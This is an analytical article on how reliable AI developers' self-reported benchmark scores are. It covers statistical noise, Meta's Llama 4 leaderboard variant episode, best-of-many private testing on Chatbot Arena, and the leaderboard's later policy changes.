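# How reliable are AI developers' own benchmark scores and technical reports as evidence of capability?

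## What developers publish about their models and why rivals read it

When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek announces an AI model, it also publishes test scores. The company chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results, often before the public can use the model. Customers use the scores to choose a product. Competitors and governments use them to estimate which developer is ahead and by how much, and they have to decide how far to trust scores published by a company that benefits from good results.

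### The documents and their authors

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The tasks might be multiple-choice physics questions, mathematics problems with a single numerical answer, or real software faults for the model to repair. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. University researchers, non-profit groups and AI companies all write benchmarks. A result is self-reported if the model's developer produced and published it. An independent replication is a measurement of the same model by someone else, on the same benchmark or a comparable one.

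Developers tend to publish the scores they report for a model first in a launch announcement and then in more detail in a technical report, which also describes how they built the model. A system card covers safety, including tests for misbehaviour and for dangerous capabilities such as breaking into a computer network. The developer's own staff write both the technical report and the system card.

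A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by score. The people who maintain a benchmark often run a leaderboard for it, and some organisations rank models across many benchmarks. The firm Artificial Analysis does this commercially, and the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Some leaderboards accept scores that developers send in, so a score on a leaderboard is not necessarily independent.

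Readers can almost never compare a published benchmark score with another party's score for the same model and benchmark. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) pooled 101,955 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs. That party is often an outside tester rather than the developer. Scores reported only by the developer were most common on agentic benchmarks, where a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps (15.1 percent), and least common on safety benchmarks (0.8 percent).

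### What an outsider can check

A model's weights are the numbers that training produced, and anyone who has them can run the model. Most of the leading Chinese developers publish theirs for download. An outsider can then run the model on rented machines, choose every setting, repeat a test a hundred times and return to the identical file a year later. The developer never sees the questions and can't swap in a different model. A US agency has tested several Chinese models whose weights are published. But nobody can work out from the weights what the training cost or identify all the text used in it.

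Other developers keep the weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer send text to the developer's computers and get the model's answer back. An outsider can still measure a score, but the developer can update the model or add filters without changing its name. The developer also receives the test questions, which is a problem for a held-out benchmark, one whose tasks the developer is not supposed to have seen. One model name can also cover several settings. Epoch AI's data, for example, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 separately at low, medium, high and extra-high effort. These settings change the test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, so a test at medium effort does not replicate one at high effort.

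Only the developer and the outsiders it invites can test an unreleased model. Everyone else has to rely on what the developer says and whatever the invited testers are free to publish.

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, so the models outsiders can examine most closely are slightly less capable than the best. Chinese models may also become less open. A joint report published in November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party noted that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, foreign governments would have to judge those models from their developers' documents or through whatever access Beijing still allowed.

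Outsiders with access also need the settings to rerun a test, including at least the maximum answer length and the temperature, which governs how randomly the model picks its words. Reuel and colleagues found at least one of these settings missing from 96.5 percent of results. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside testers had filled in 16.6 percent of the settings fields and the developers 0.0 percent. The developers' figure may be partly due to how the database gathers its entries. It relies on automatic converters, scraped leaderboards and volunteers, which could miss a setting that a developer mentioned deep in an appendix.

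### Why a government wants to know

The debate over slowing AI development is the clearest example of why these estimates matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for AI companies, including his own, to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which Amodei regards as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

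Amodei argues that the second step has a limit, because democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow by more, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, opened a December 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk with the passage. On this argument, democracies could slow down for six months with a seven-month lead but not with a four-month one. An inflated Chinese score makes the lead look smaller than it is, and an inflated American score makes it look larger.

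The usual measure is the capability lag, the number of months a rival takes to match a leading model's measured level. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. More recent estimates are close to that average. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, puts the lag at six and a half months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 if China could no longer learn from American models and methods. The longer lag matters for the budget because a slower American frontier would also give Chinese companies less to follow. These estimates may well rely on the same index, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

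Gaps between models can be misleading when expressed as percentages. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28 percent lower. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method. A percentage gap also depends on the scale used. If one model scores 97 out of 100 on a test and another scores 94, the gap is about 3 percent, but the second model makes twice as many mistakes.

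An average over many skills can also hide how well a model performs at the one skill a government fears. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner concluded that China can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Part of their evidence was a report by an American AI developer that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They therefore relied partly on a test run by one of Zhipu's competitors, though others could at least repeat it because the Zhipu model's weights are public.

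Some people think the debate over how many months the US leads by misses the point. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage is computing power, about nine times China's, and that the US could use some of its few months' lead for safety and regain the time through faster research. (80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16.) Qian doubts that measurement drives the decisions. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked "How far ahead is far ahead?" and got no clear answer, although evaluations had put Chinese models behind for at least a year. People who accept the scores still worry that China has some advantage the benchmarks do not capture. That seems right as a description of the mood, but officials do argue in months. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead official on AI, has put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded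 that "every month counts".

### How a true number can mislead

A developer can publish a figure that it really measured and still mislead readers. This is a bigger problem for readers than fabricated figures.

A developer may have tested a different variant of its model, meaning a version with the same name or origin but different training or settings. The best-known case is Meta's Llama 4, which appeared on a prominent leaderboard in 2025 in a version Meta had not released. The developer may also have reported selectively, running many tests, or one test many times, and publishing the favourable results. Contamination is also possible. This means the benchmark's questions or answers were in the training data, so the model may be recalling answers it should be working out. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train on text from the internet, where people post benchmark questions.

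Scores also depend on the test setup, which is everything around the model during the test: the prompt, the tools, the surrounding program, the token budget (how much text the model may produce) and the number of attempts. A model that gets sixteen tries at each problem will usually beat the same model with one try, and readers cannot tell which happened if the developer does not state the setup. Finally, a document may leave out other information that readers need, such as what the training data was or that nobody tested for a dangerous capability.

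All of these issues affect whether a score means what it appears to mean, which is separate from whether the benchmark measures anything useful. A company could test the released model on fresh questions, disclose every setting, and report a sound score on a test that has little to do with the work anyone wants done. A developer can also report badly on an excellent benchmark. Independent replication can expose a wrong model variant or an undisclosed setup, but it can't fix a poor benchmark, because the outsider runs the same test. For much the same reason, it won't catch contamination if it reuses the old questions.

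Organisations that measure the same thing often report different scores. Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than 5 percent in 94 of 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported the same metric. Among all pairings with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2 percent, so the 181 groups are a small and perhaps unusual subset. The 5 percent threshold also doesn't account for chance, which alone can produce a gap that large on a short test.

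### How much of a gap is noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool that its writers might have used. A model's score on the test is then an estimate of its skill on the whole pool. If the model answers a fraction *p* of *n* right-or-wrong questions correctly, the standard error of that estimate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

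If a model scores 90 percent on GPQA Diamond, a popular set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or about 2.1 percentage points. That is roughly four questions. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 86 to 94 percent. The standard error is smaller on longer tests, and with 5,000 questions it would be 0.4 points at the same score.

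The error in the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. Two models scoring near 90 percent on this test must therefore differ by about 5.9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which removes the luck they share from facing the same easy and hard questions. If their results correlate at 0.5, the threshold falls to about 4.2 points, but readers can make this comparison only if they have each model's answers to the individual questions.

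An outsider who reruns a developer's test on the same model and the same questions is in a slightly better position, because only the model's variation from run to run can then make the scores differ by chance. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Chance should therefore produce a difference of more than about 5.9 points in only one rerun out of 20. If a developer reports 90, chance could easily explain an outsider's score of 87, but a score of 75 would need another explanation.

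The simple formula for a score's standard error assumes that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.34 points, while the simple formula gave 0.44. The standard error also covers only luck, so a model that has memorised the answers will get a high score with a small standard error.

The same uncertainty affects estimates of how many months Chinese models lag American ones, which policymakers argue about. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, at 144.6 on its index, with a range of 141.0 to 147.2. OpenAI's o3 had passed 144.6 in April 2025, which makes the lag seven and a half months. The lag grows to ten months if DeepSeek's score is at the bottom of its range, where the comparison is with OpenAI's o3-mini from January, and shrinks to under five if it is at the top,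 where the comparison is with xAI's Grok 4 from July. These estimates don't account for error in the American scores, and they already vary too much to measure the lag to the nearest month.

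## Llama 4: the model on the leaderboard was not the model released

In April 2025, Meta advertised a leaderboard score earned by one variant of Llama 4 but released a different variant. Outsiders noticed the difference within two days, and a week after the launch they had a ranking for the released version.

### The release and the retest

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two models with downloadable weights, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks and roughly matched DeepSeek's V3 at reasoning and coding. It also reported that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

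LMArena, then also called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which only the gap between two ratings matters. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected probability that a visitor prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

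A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64 percent of the votes.

LMArena's visitors produced the 1417 score and Meta only repeated it, so it was not self-reported in the usual sense. But Meta had chosen which model the visitors would judge, and outside testing does not prevent a developer from doing that.

Users soon noticed that the Maverick on LMArena behaved very differently from the one they could download. On 8 April LMArena responded by releasing more than 2,000 head-to-head results with the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement that day, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model, listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also promised to test the version Meta had released.

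By 12 April the released Maverick was 32nd on the leaderboard. It ranked below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024 (Neowin, *Unmodified Llama 4 Maverick ranks below rivals following Meta cheating allegations*).

The fall from second to 32nd shows how far the advertised rank misled people, because both ranks come from the same kind of vote, but it is a poor measure of how good the released model was. As The Decoder (2025) noted, the rating differences between models were often marginal, so a small loss of points could move a model down many places. The same leaderboard also ranked the older Qwen 2.5 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many people were using for serious work.

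### Why a chattier model wins votes

LMArena has visitors vote for whichever answer they like better, and doesn't check answers against a key. People often like an answer that is longer, warmer and more neatly laid out, even if it is no more accurate.

LMArena staff measured this effect the same month. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the votes to estimate how much each feature of an answer changes the odds of winning when the other features stay the same. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.238. The next largest was the penalty for a negative tone, at 0.043. Headings, lists and bold type each helped a little, and the number of emojis made almost no difference.

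Chen and colleagues also counted how often answers in one tone beat answers in another. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 98 points under the rating formula. Part of that lead may have nothing to do with tone, because better models may also give more positive answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of tone from that of model quality.

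The experimental Maverick had most of the features that win votes. The Decoder found that its answers in the published battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a paper on measuring the personality of AI models, compared the LMArena version with the public one and rated the strength of each difference. The LMArena version was more verbose (0.97), used more bold and italic text (0.96), sounded more enthusiastic (0.95) and complimented the user more (0.92). It was also somewhat worse at keeping to a requested output format (−0.14), which matters mainly when another program has to read the answer. The differences in admitting uncertainty and refusing requests were close to zero.

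Meta may have had reasons besides winning votes to tune the experimental version. It runs chat assistants in WhatsApp and Messenger, so it had a commercial reason to want a friendlier model. But the version it offered for download was a different one.

LMArena already had a partial remedy called style control, which adjusts ratings for length and formatting. With it on, the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth, with a rating of 1307. Chen and colleagues found that it dropped in rank when they adjusted for tone and emojis as well. A reader who checked the style-controlled table in the first few days would have been a little more sceptical but still have thought that Meta had a top-five model. Only the retest showed how the released version ranked.

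### What other testers found

Most of Meta's other claims concerned ordinary benchmarks with right and wrong answers, and anyone could run the released weights on similar tests. Maverick did much better on these. On 7 April The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis had given it 49 points on an index of seven tests, compared with 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for the latest DeepSeek V3. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page lists it as 15th of 101 tracked models at its release. It solved 73 percent of the competition mathematics problems in MATH Level 5, compared with 50 percent for a Meta model from July 2024. These tests don't replicate Meta's scores one by one, but they suggest that Maverick was about level with GPT-4o, whereas Meta had claimed it was ahead.

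Artificial Analysis then corrected its own figures, because its scoring program had been rejecting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". Once the firm accepted them, Maverick rose by one point to 50 and Scout rose from 36 to 43. Scout's seven-point gain came entirely from the change in how the firm read the answers, and it was larger than the gap between Maverick and DeepSeek V3. An outside tester's mistake can therefore explain why its scores differ from a developer's.

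The worst results were on long documents. Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens (pieces of words) at once. As evidence, Meta reported how well the model could find a detail planted in a long text and how well it predicted 10 million tokens of code. The website Fiction.live ran a harder test of whether models could follow the plot of a long story and track what each character knew. At 120,000 tokens, Scout scored 15.6 percent, Maverick 28.1 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6 percent.

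Meta's figures and Fiction.live's can both be correct. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), a newsletter article published two days after the release, described the planted-detail test as necessary but not sufficient to show that a model handles long texts well. Few people could try the advertised length. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* reported on release day that the companies offering Scout online seemed to limit it to 128,000 or 328,000 tokens.

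Meta blamed those companies for the mixed reports. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, wrote on 7 April that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready and that the companies would need several days to get them working properly. Mistakes in installing a downloaded model can make its answers worse, so this may well explain some of the bad results, and Interconnects also suspected that hosting problems caused the strangest ones. But it can't explain the LMArena gap, because Meta said it had tuned the LMArena version for chat.

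Al-Dahle also denied a more serious charge, that Meta had trained the models on test sets (the questions used to score them), writing that "we would never do that". KnowTechie traced the rumour to a post on a Chinese social media platform, supposedly by a former Meta employee who had resigned over the company's practices. Little evidence supported the rumour, but the independent scores don't disprove it, because outsiders who reuse public questions can't tell whether a model was trained on them. To settle the matter, someone would have had to compare Maverick's scores on old questions with its scores on new ones of the same difficulty.

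Meta also published claims that nobody else could test. It said that Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model still in training, beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Williams (2026) observed in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* that Meta had still not released Behemoth a year later.

### LeCun's account

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's summary of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks to improve the numbers. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

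LeCun's account is good evidence that the substitution was deliberate and that people inside Meta saw it as a way to improve the results. Until then, Meta had described it as routine experimentation with different versions. His account doesn't establish how widespread the practice was. "Different models for different benchmarks" could mean that Meta tuned a separate version for each of several tests, or that it used the chat version on LMArena and the released version everywhere else. The second reading would fit the independent results better. He named no other benchmark and didn't estimate how many points Meta had gained. His reported remarks also don't support the rumour about test sets.

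LeCun also didn't lead the team. In an earlier post, covered in The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role*, he wrote that Meta's GenAI team had developed Llama 2, 3 and 4, while he had played a "very indirect" role in the first Llama and had argued for releasing Llama 2 openly. He ran a separate research group. By the time of the interview, he was also starting his own company and openly criticising Meta's leadership and its bet on language models. He was senior enough to have heard what happened, so his account is credible on the main point but much less reliable on the details.

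Later writers have read more into his words than they support. Williams wrote that the Llama 4 models had done well on benchmarks only because of the fudging, but Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI got respectable scores from the downloadable version. Fortune (2026) wrote that Meta had admitted to using several specialised, unreleased versions to raise scores in particular areas, but Meta's statements in April 2025 covered only the chat version.

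The damage to Meta's credibility lasted at least a year. Williams quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 listed Meta among the companies whose statements about their models' capabilities can't be trusted. When Meta published strong scores for its next model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Fortune reported them but reminded readers of Llama 4 and said independent experts still had to confirm the scores.

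### What a careful reader could have known

Meta could argue that it had disclosed the difference, since its announcement contained the words "experimental chat version" and the model's name on LMArena ended in "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that the tested model was labelled "optimized for conversationality" and that no rule specifically forbade entering a customised model.

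The defence is partly right. Willison quoted the phrase about the experimental version in his notes on release day. Interconnects concluded from Meta's text alone that the LMArena model was a different one, and pointed readers to the fine print under Meta's chart. It also called the results "fake", which is too strong, because people did cast those votes for a real model. Anyone who read the announcement closely on 5 April could have known that the 1417 rating belonged to a special version and should not count as a score for the downloadable model.

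But Meta never said that the result did not apply to the freely available model, as heise online noted. Its wording even suggested that the result did apply, because it gave the score in a sentence praising Maverick's ratio of performance to cost, combining the price of one model with the rating of another. Meta also did not mention that it had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that number later that month.

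LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. A reader who knew this policy would have been more trusting, because it gave them good reason to think that the model in second place was publicly available. LMArena listed the model even though it was not, so LMArena shares some of the blame.

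Even a careful reader could not have known the size of the gap on the first day. The weights were public, so anyone could have compared the two versions' answers and seen that their styles differed. But a rating requires many votes from LMArena's visitors, and only LMArena could collect them. A rival government reading the announcement that weekend should have ignored the 1417 rating and waited for the retest.

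### LMArena's new rule

In its 8 April statement, LMArena promised to update its policies to prevent the confusion from recurring. The rule that directly addresses the Llama 4 problem came later. The policy that LMArena (2025) published on 8 September still required only that a listed model be publicly available through its weights, an API or a service such as a chatbot. Developers could still test unreleased models anonymously, and if they then released one, LMArena would mark its score as preliminary until enough people had voted on it after the release.

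By the following spring the organisation had shortened its name to Arena and closed the gap in its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, a developer can have a score published up to two weeks before a model's release only if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

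The rule was still in force in October 2026. By then, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also required models to be available worldwide. Arena had also removed a line that let developers choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Developers may still test several variants privately before a release.

Under this policy, Meta would have had to enter the released Maverick or make a false written statement. Arena can check a model with public weights by running it and comparing the answers. For a private model, it has to rely on the developer's written statement and on votes cast after release, which should lower the rating if the public version is worse. Developers also have to keep a model available for only 30 days, so a company that later updates a private model could keep a rating based partly on votes for the old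 version.

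## Private testing on Chatbot Arena: publishing the best of many scores

Meta's testing of 27 private variants would be a problem even if it had released the exact model it entered. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the highest score will, on average, publish a score that is too high, even though real visitors cast every vote. In spring 2025, outside researchers and the leaderboard's operators argued over the size of this error, with estimates ranging from 11 points to about 100.

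### How votes become a score

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank sports players. Its formula turns the gap between two ratings into a probability of winning, with a 100-point lead worth about 64 percent of the votes. Arena applies the formula in reverse: it starts from the votes and looks for the set of ratings that makes them as probable as possible. If model $w_k$ beat model $l_k$ in vote *k*, and *P* is the probability from the formula, the estimated ratings are

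$$\hat{R} = \arg\max_{R} \sum_k \ln P(w_k \text{ beats } l_k)$$

With this method, Arena can compare two models that have never faced each other. Suppose A wins 64 percent of its votes against B, and B wins 64 percent against C. A is then rated 100 points above B and 200 above C, so A's predicted win rate against C is 76 percent. If Arena averaged win rates instead, a model could raise its rank by facing weak opponents.

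Scores based on few votes are imprecise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a formula for the standard error after *n* votes between evenly matched models:

$$SE \approx \frac{347.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error is therefore 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. Arena now requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. It also considers confidence intervals when it ranks models, so two models with overlapping intervals can share a rank.

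### What the auditors found

For the paper, Singh, Nan and colleagues audited the leaderboard using records of about 2 million battles (votes between two models) and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They became suspicious when Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to visitors less often than its proprietary rivals.

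Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, so the auditors looked for them on the site. From January to March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Arena discards a vote if a model reveals its identity, so the questions should not have affected anyone's score. The auditors attributed 27 private variants to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon, and found none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images.

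These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. Some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Meta was also preparing Llama 4 during those three months, so it may have been testing more than usual. More importantly, the auditors never saw the private scores, so they could not show that Meta had chosen its highest scorer, or even that all 27 variants were competing for the same release. Some variants appeared dozens of times in the sample and others only once or twice, so Meta may have dropped some of them early.

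Private tests also give developers data, because each battle sends them a prompt from a real visitor. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34 percent of the sampled battles, compared with about 3 percent for the most-shown model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

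Arena also objected that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8 percent when the true figure was 40.9 percent. The gap comes mostly from different definitions of "open". The revised paper gives 8.9 percent for models with fully open-source licences and 29.7 percent for other models with downloadable weights. These add up to 38.6 percent, which is close to Arena's figure.

### What Arena data is worth in training

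The auditors also tested whether training on Arena data helps a model do well on Arena-style questions. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model with the same settings, taking 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples from Arena battles and the rest from Cohere's own collection.

They then gave each copy the 500 prompts in ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult questions from Arena users. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of the comparisons, the copy with 30 percent Arena data won 42.7 percent, and the copy with 70 percent won 49.9 percent. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent. The Arena data made the model much better at Arena-style questions without improving its general knowledge.

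The paper describes the increase from 23.5 to 49.9 percent as a relative gain of 112 percent. Arena objected that this is not reliable evidence about its leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions judged by an AI, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena's. But Arena's objection is a good one, because that correlation could weaken for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

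The copy trained without Arena data is also a weak comparison, because large developers have plenty of other conversations to train on. If visitors had voted exactly as GPT-4o did, the gain would have been about 200 Arena points, far more than a developer could get from lucky votes. Nobody has shown that this gain would carry over to human voters.

Old prompts can still help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer with a large sample of one month's prompts therefore has some of the next month's test in advance.

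"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that Arena had effectively stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. An inactive model keeps a score based on the questions people asked while it was being shown. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of questions, removing one model halfway through changed the final order of all four. Removing models could therefore make comparisons with older ones unreliable, but the simulation doesn't show how often rankings changed this way on the real leaderboard.

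### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters *N* equally good variants. Their scores will still differ, because each variant meets different opponents, questions and voters. Let *F(x)* be the probability that one variant scores *x* or less. If the scores are independent, the probability that all of them score *x* or less is $F(x)^N$. The expected difference between the best score and an ordinary one is then

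$$E[\text{best}] - E[\text{one}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - F(x)^N\right) dx$$

A probability between 0 and 1 gets smaller when raised to a power of two or more, so the difference is positive whenever luck affects the scores. Each score is right on average, but the developer publishes the one that luck raised the most.

If the scores follow a bell curve with standard error σ, the best of *N* is too high by $c_N\sigma$ on average, where $c_N$ is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. This multiplier is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

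If 27 equally capable variants each get 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points and the best score should be about 2.00 × 11 = 22 points too high. If each variant gets about 4,800 votes, the standard error falls to 5 points and the best of 50 scores should be about 2.25 × 5 = 11 points too high.

| Equal variants tested | Extra points with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each | With 4,800 votes each |
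|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 8 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 11 |

More votes reduce the error considerably, while going from 27 to 50 variants increases it only a little. An extra 22 points corresponds to winning about 53 percent of votes against an equal opponent. This small advantage can move a model several places up a leaderboard where scores are close.

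*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates in an appendix an error of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, compared with 14 in the table. The appendix's figure is higher because it uses the approximation $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which is accurate only when the number of variants, *N*, is extremely large. It overstates the error for the numbers of variants that developers test.

### Two tests on the real leaderboard

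Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that can read images, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena objected that the auditors had left out the confidence intervals. It gave the scores as 1069, plus or minus 27, and 1054, plus or minus about 20. These intervals imply a standard error of about 17 points for the difference between the scores, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 or 17 points.

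Arena was right that the two scores were consistent with each other, but a developer that published only the 1069 would still be reporting the luckier result. The average of the auditors' two scores, about 1060, is a better estimate, so the published score would probably have been eight or nine points too high.

The auditors also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Arena's reply gave no intervals for this pair. If the scores were about as uncertain as those of the 8B entries, luck alone would produce a gap of 38 points only about once in 40 tries. Visitors probably liked one version more than the other, but one pair is little evidence of how much a developer's variants usually differ.

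### Which parts of the dispute the arithmetic settles

Singh and colleagues got the figure of 100 points from a simulation in which they drew scores from a bell curve centred on 1200 and recorded the highest. Arena replied that the result depended entirely on the spread they had chosen, which had no connection to real Arena votes.

Arena was right about this, and the paper's inconsistent figures make the problem worse. The revised version of May 2025 still says in one place that testing ten variants adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds 50. The first figure requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second requires about 27. The auditors didn't measure either spread, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the gain. The slides they presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year gave no figure in points for the simulated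 gain.

Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real votes and using identical variants, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table's figure for the same case is 14. The two estimates are close, and both put the error for equal variants much nearer to 10 points than to 100.

Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the error shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote. This is also correct, because the developer did not use those later votes to select the model. If a variant's score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 2,000 votes will reduce the error to about seven points. But the developer can announce the inflated score on launch day, when it gets the most attention, before the new votes bring it down.

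In practice, developers test variants that differ, and the two sides define "bias" differently in this case. If a developer tested 27 variants whose true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, and measured each with a standard error of 11, the highest scorer could be expected to score about 46 points above the average variant. About 35 of those points would reflect a model that visitors prefer, and 11 would be luck. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias and conclude that some of it will remain however many people vote. Arena counts only the part due to luck, and says that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. In a statement that The Decoder quoted, it said that if private testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

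Arena has the better argument if the developer releases the variant that won, which Meta did not do with Maverick. In that case, there is no reason to subtract the 35 points when judging how much people like the released model. But the score is weaker evidence of how capable the developer's models are, because the developer chose the variant that did best with Arena's voters, who tend to prefer longer answers. Another variant might have been better at the reader's own tasks.

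Even real gains can be unfair to competitors. A company that tests 27 variants and publishes the best score can beat a competitor that enters only one, even if the competitor's models are better on average. The auditors said Arena had told only a few favoured companies that they could test many variants privately. Arena denied any favouritism, saying that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as Arena's systems could handle. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

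Cohere's count is weak evidence of equal treatment, because Singh and colleagues say the company had never tested privately on Arena before their investigation. Arena also promised to state in a future policy that every developer may test several variants. That suggests the earlier policy was unclear on this point, though it doesn't necessarily mean Arena was deliberately favouring large companies.

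### What Arena has changed since

In its reply, Arena promised to label a score "provisional" if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would stay until 2,000 people had voted on the model after its release. Arena instead adopted a "preliminary" label in its *Leaderboard Policy* (LMArena, 2025). This label is broader because it applies even if the developer tested only one variant, but the policy doesn't specify how many new votes are needed to remove it. The policy also allows all developers to test several variants and commits Arena to publishing a list of retired models.

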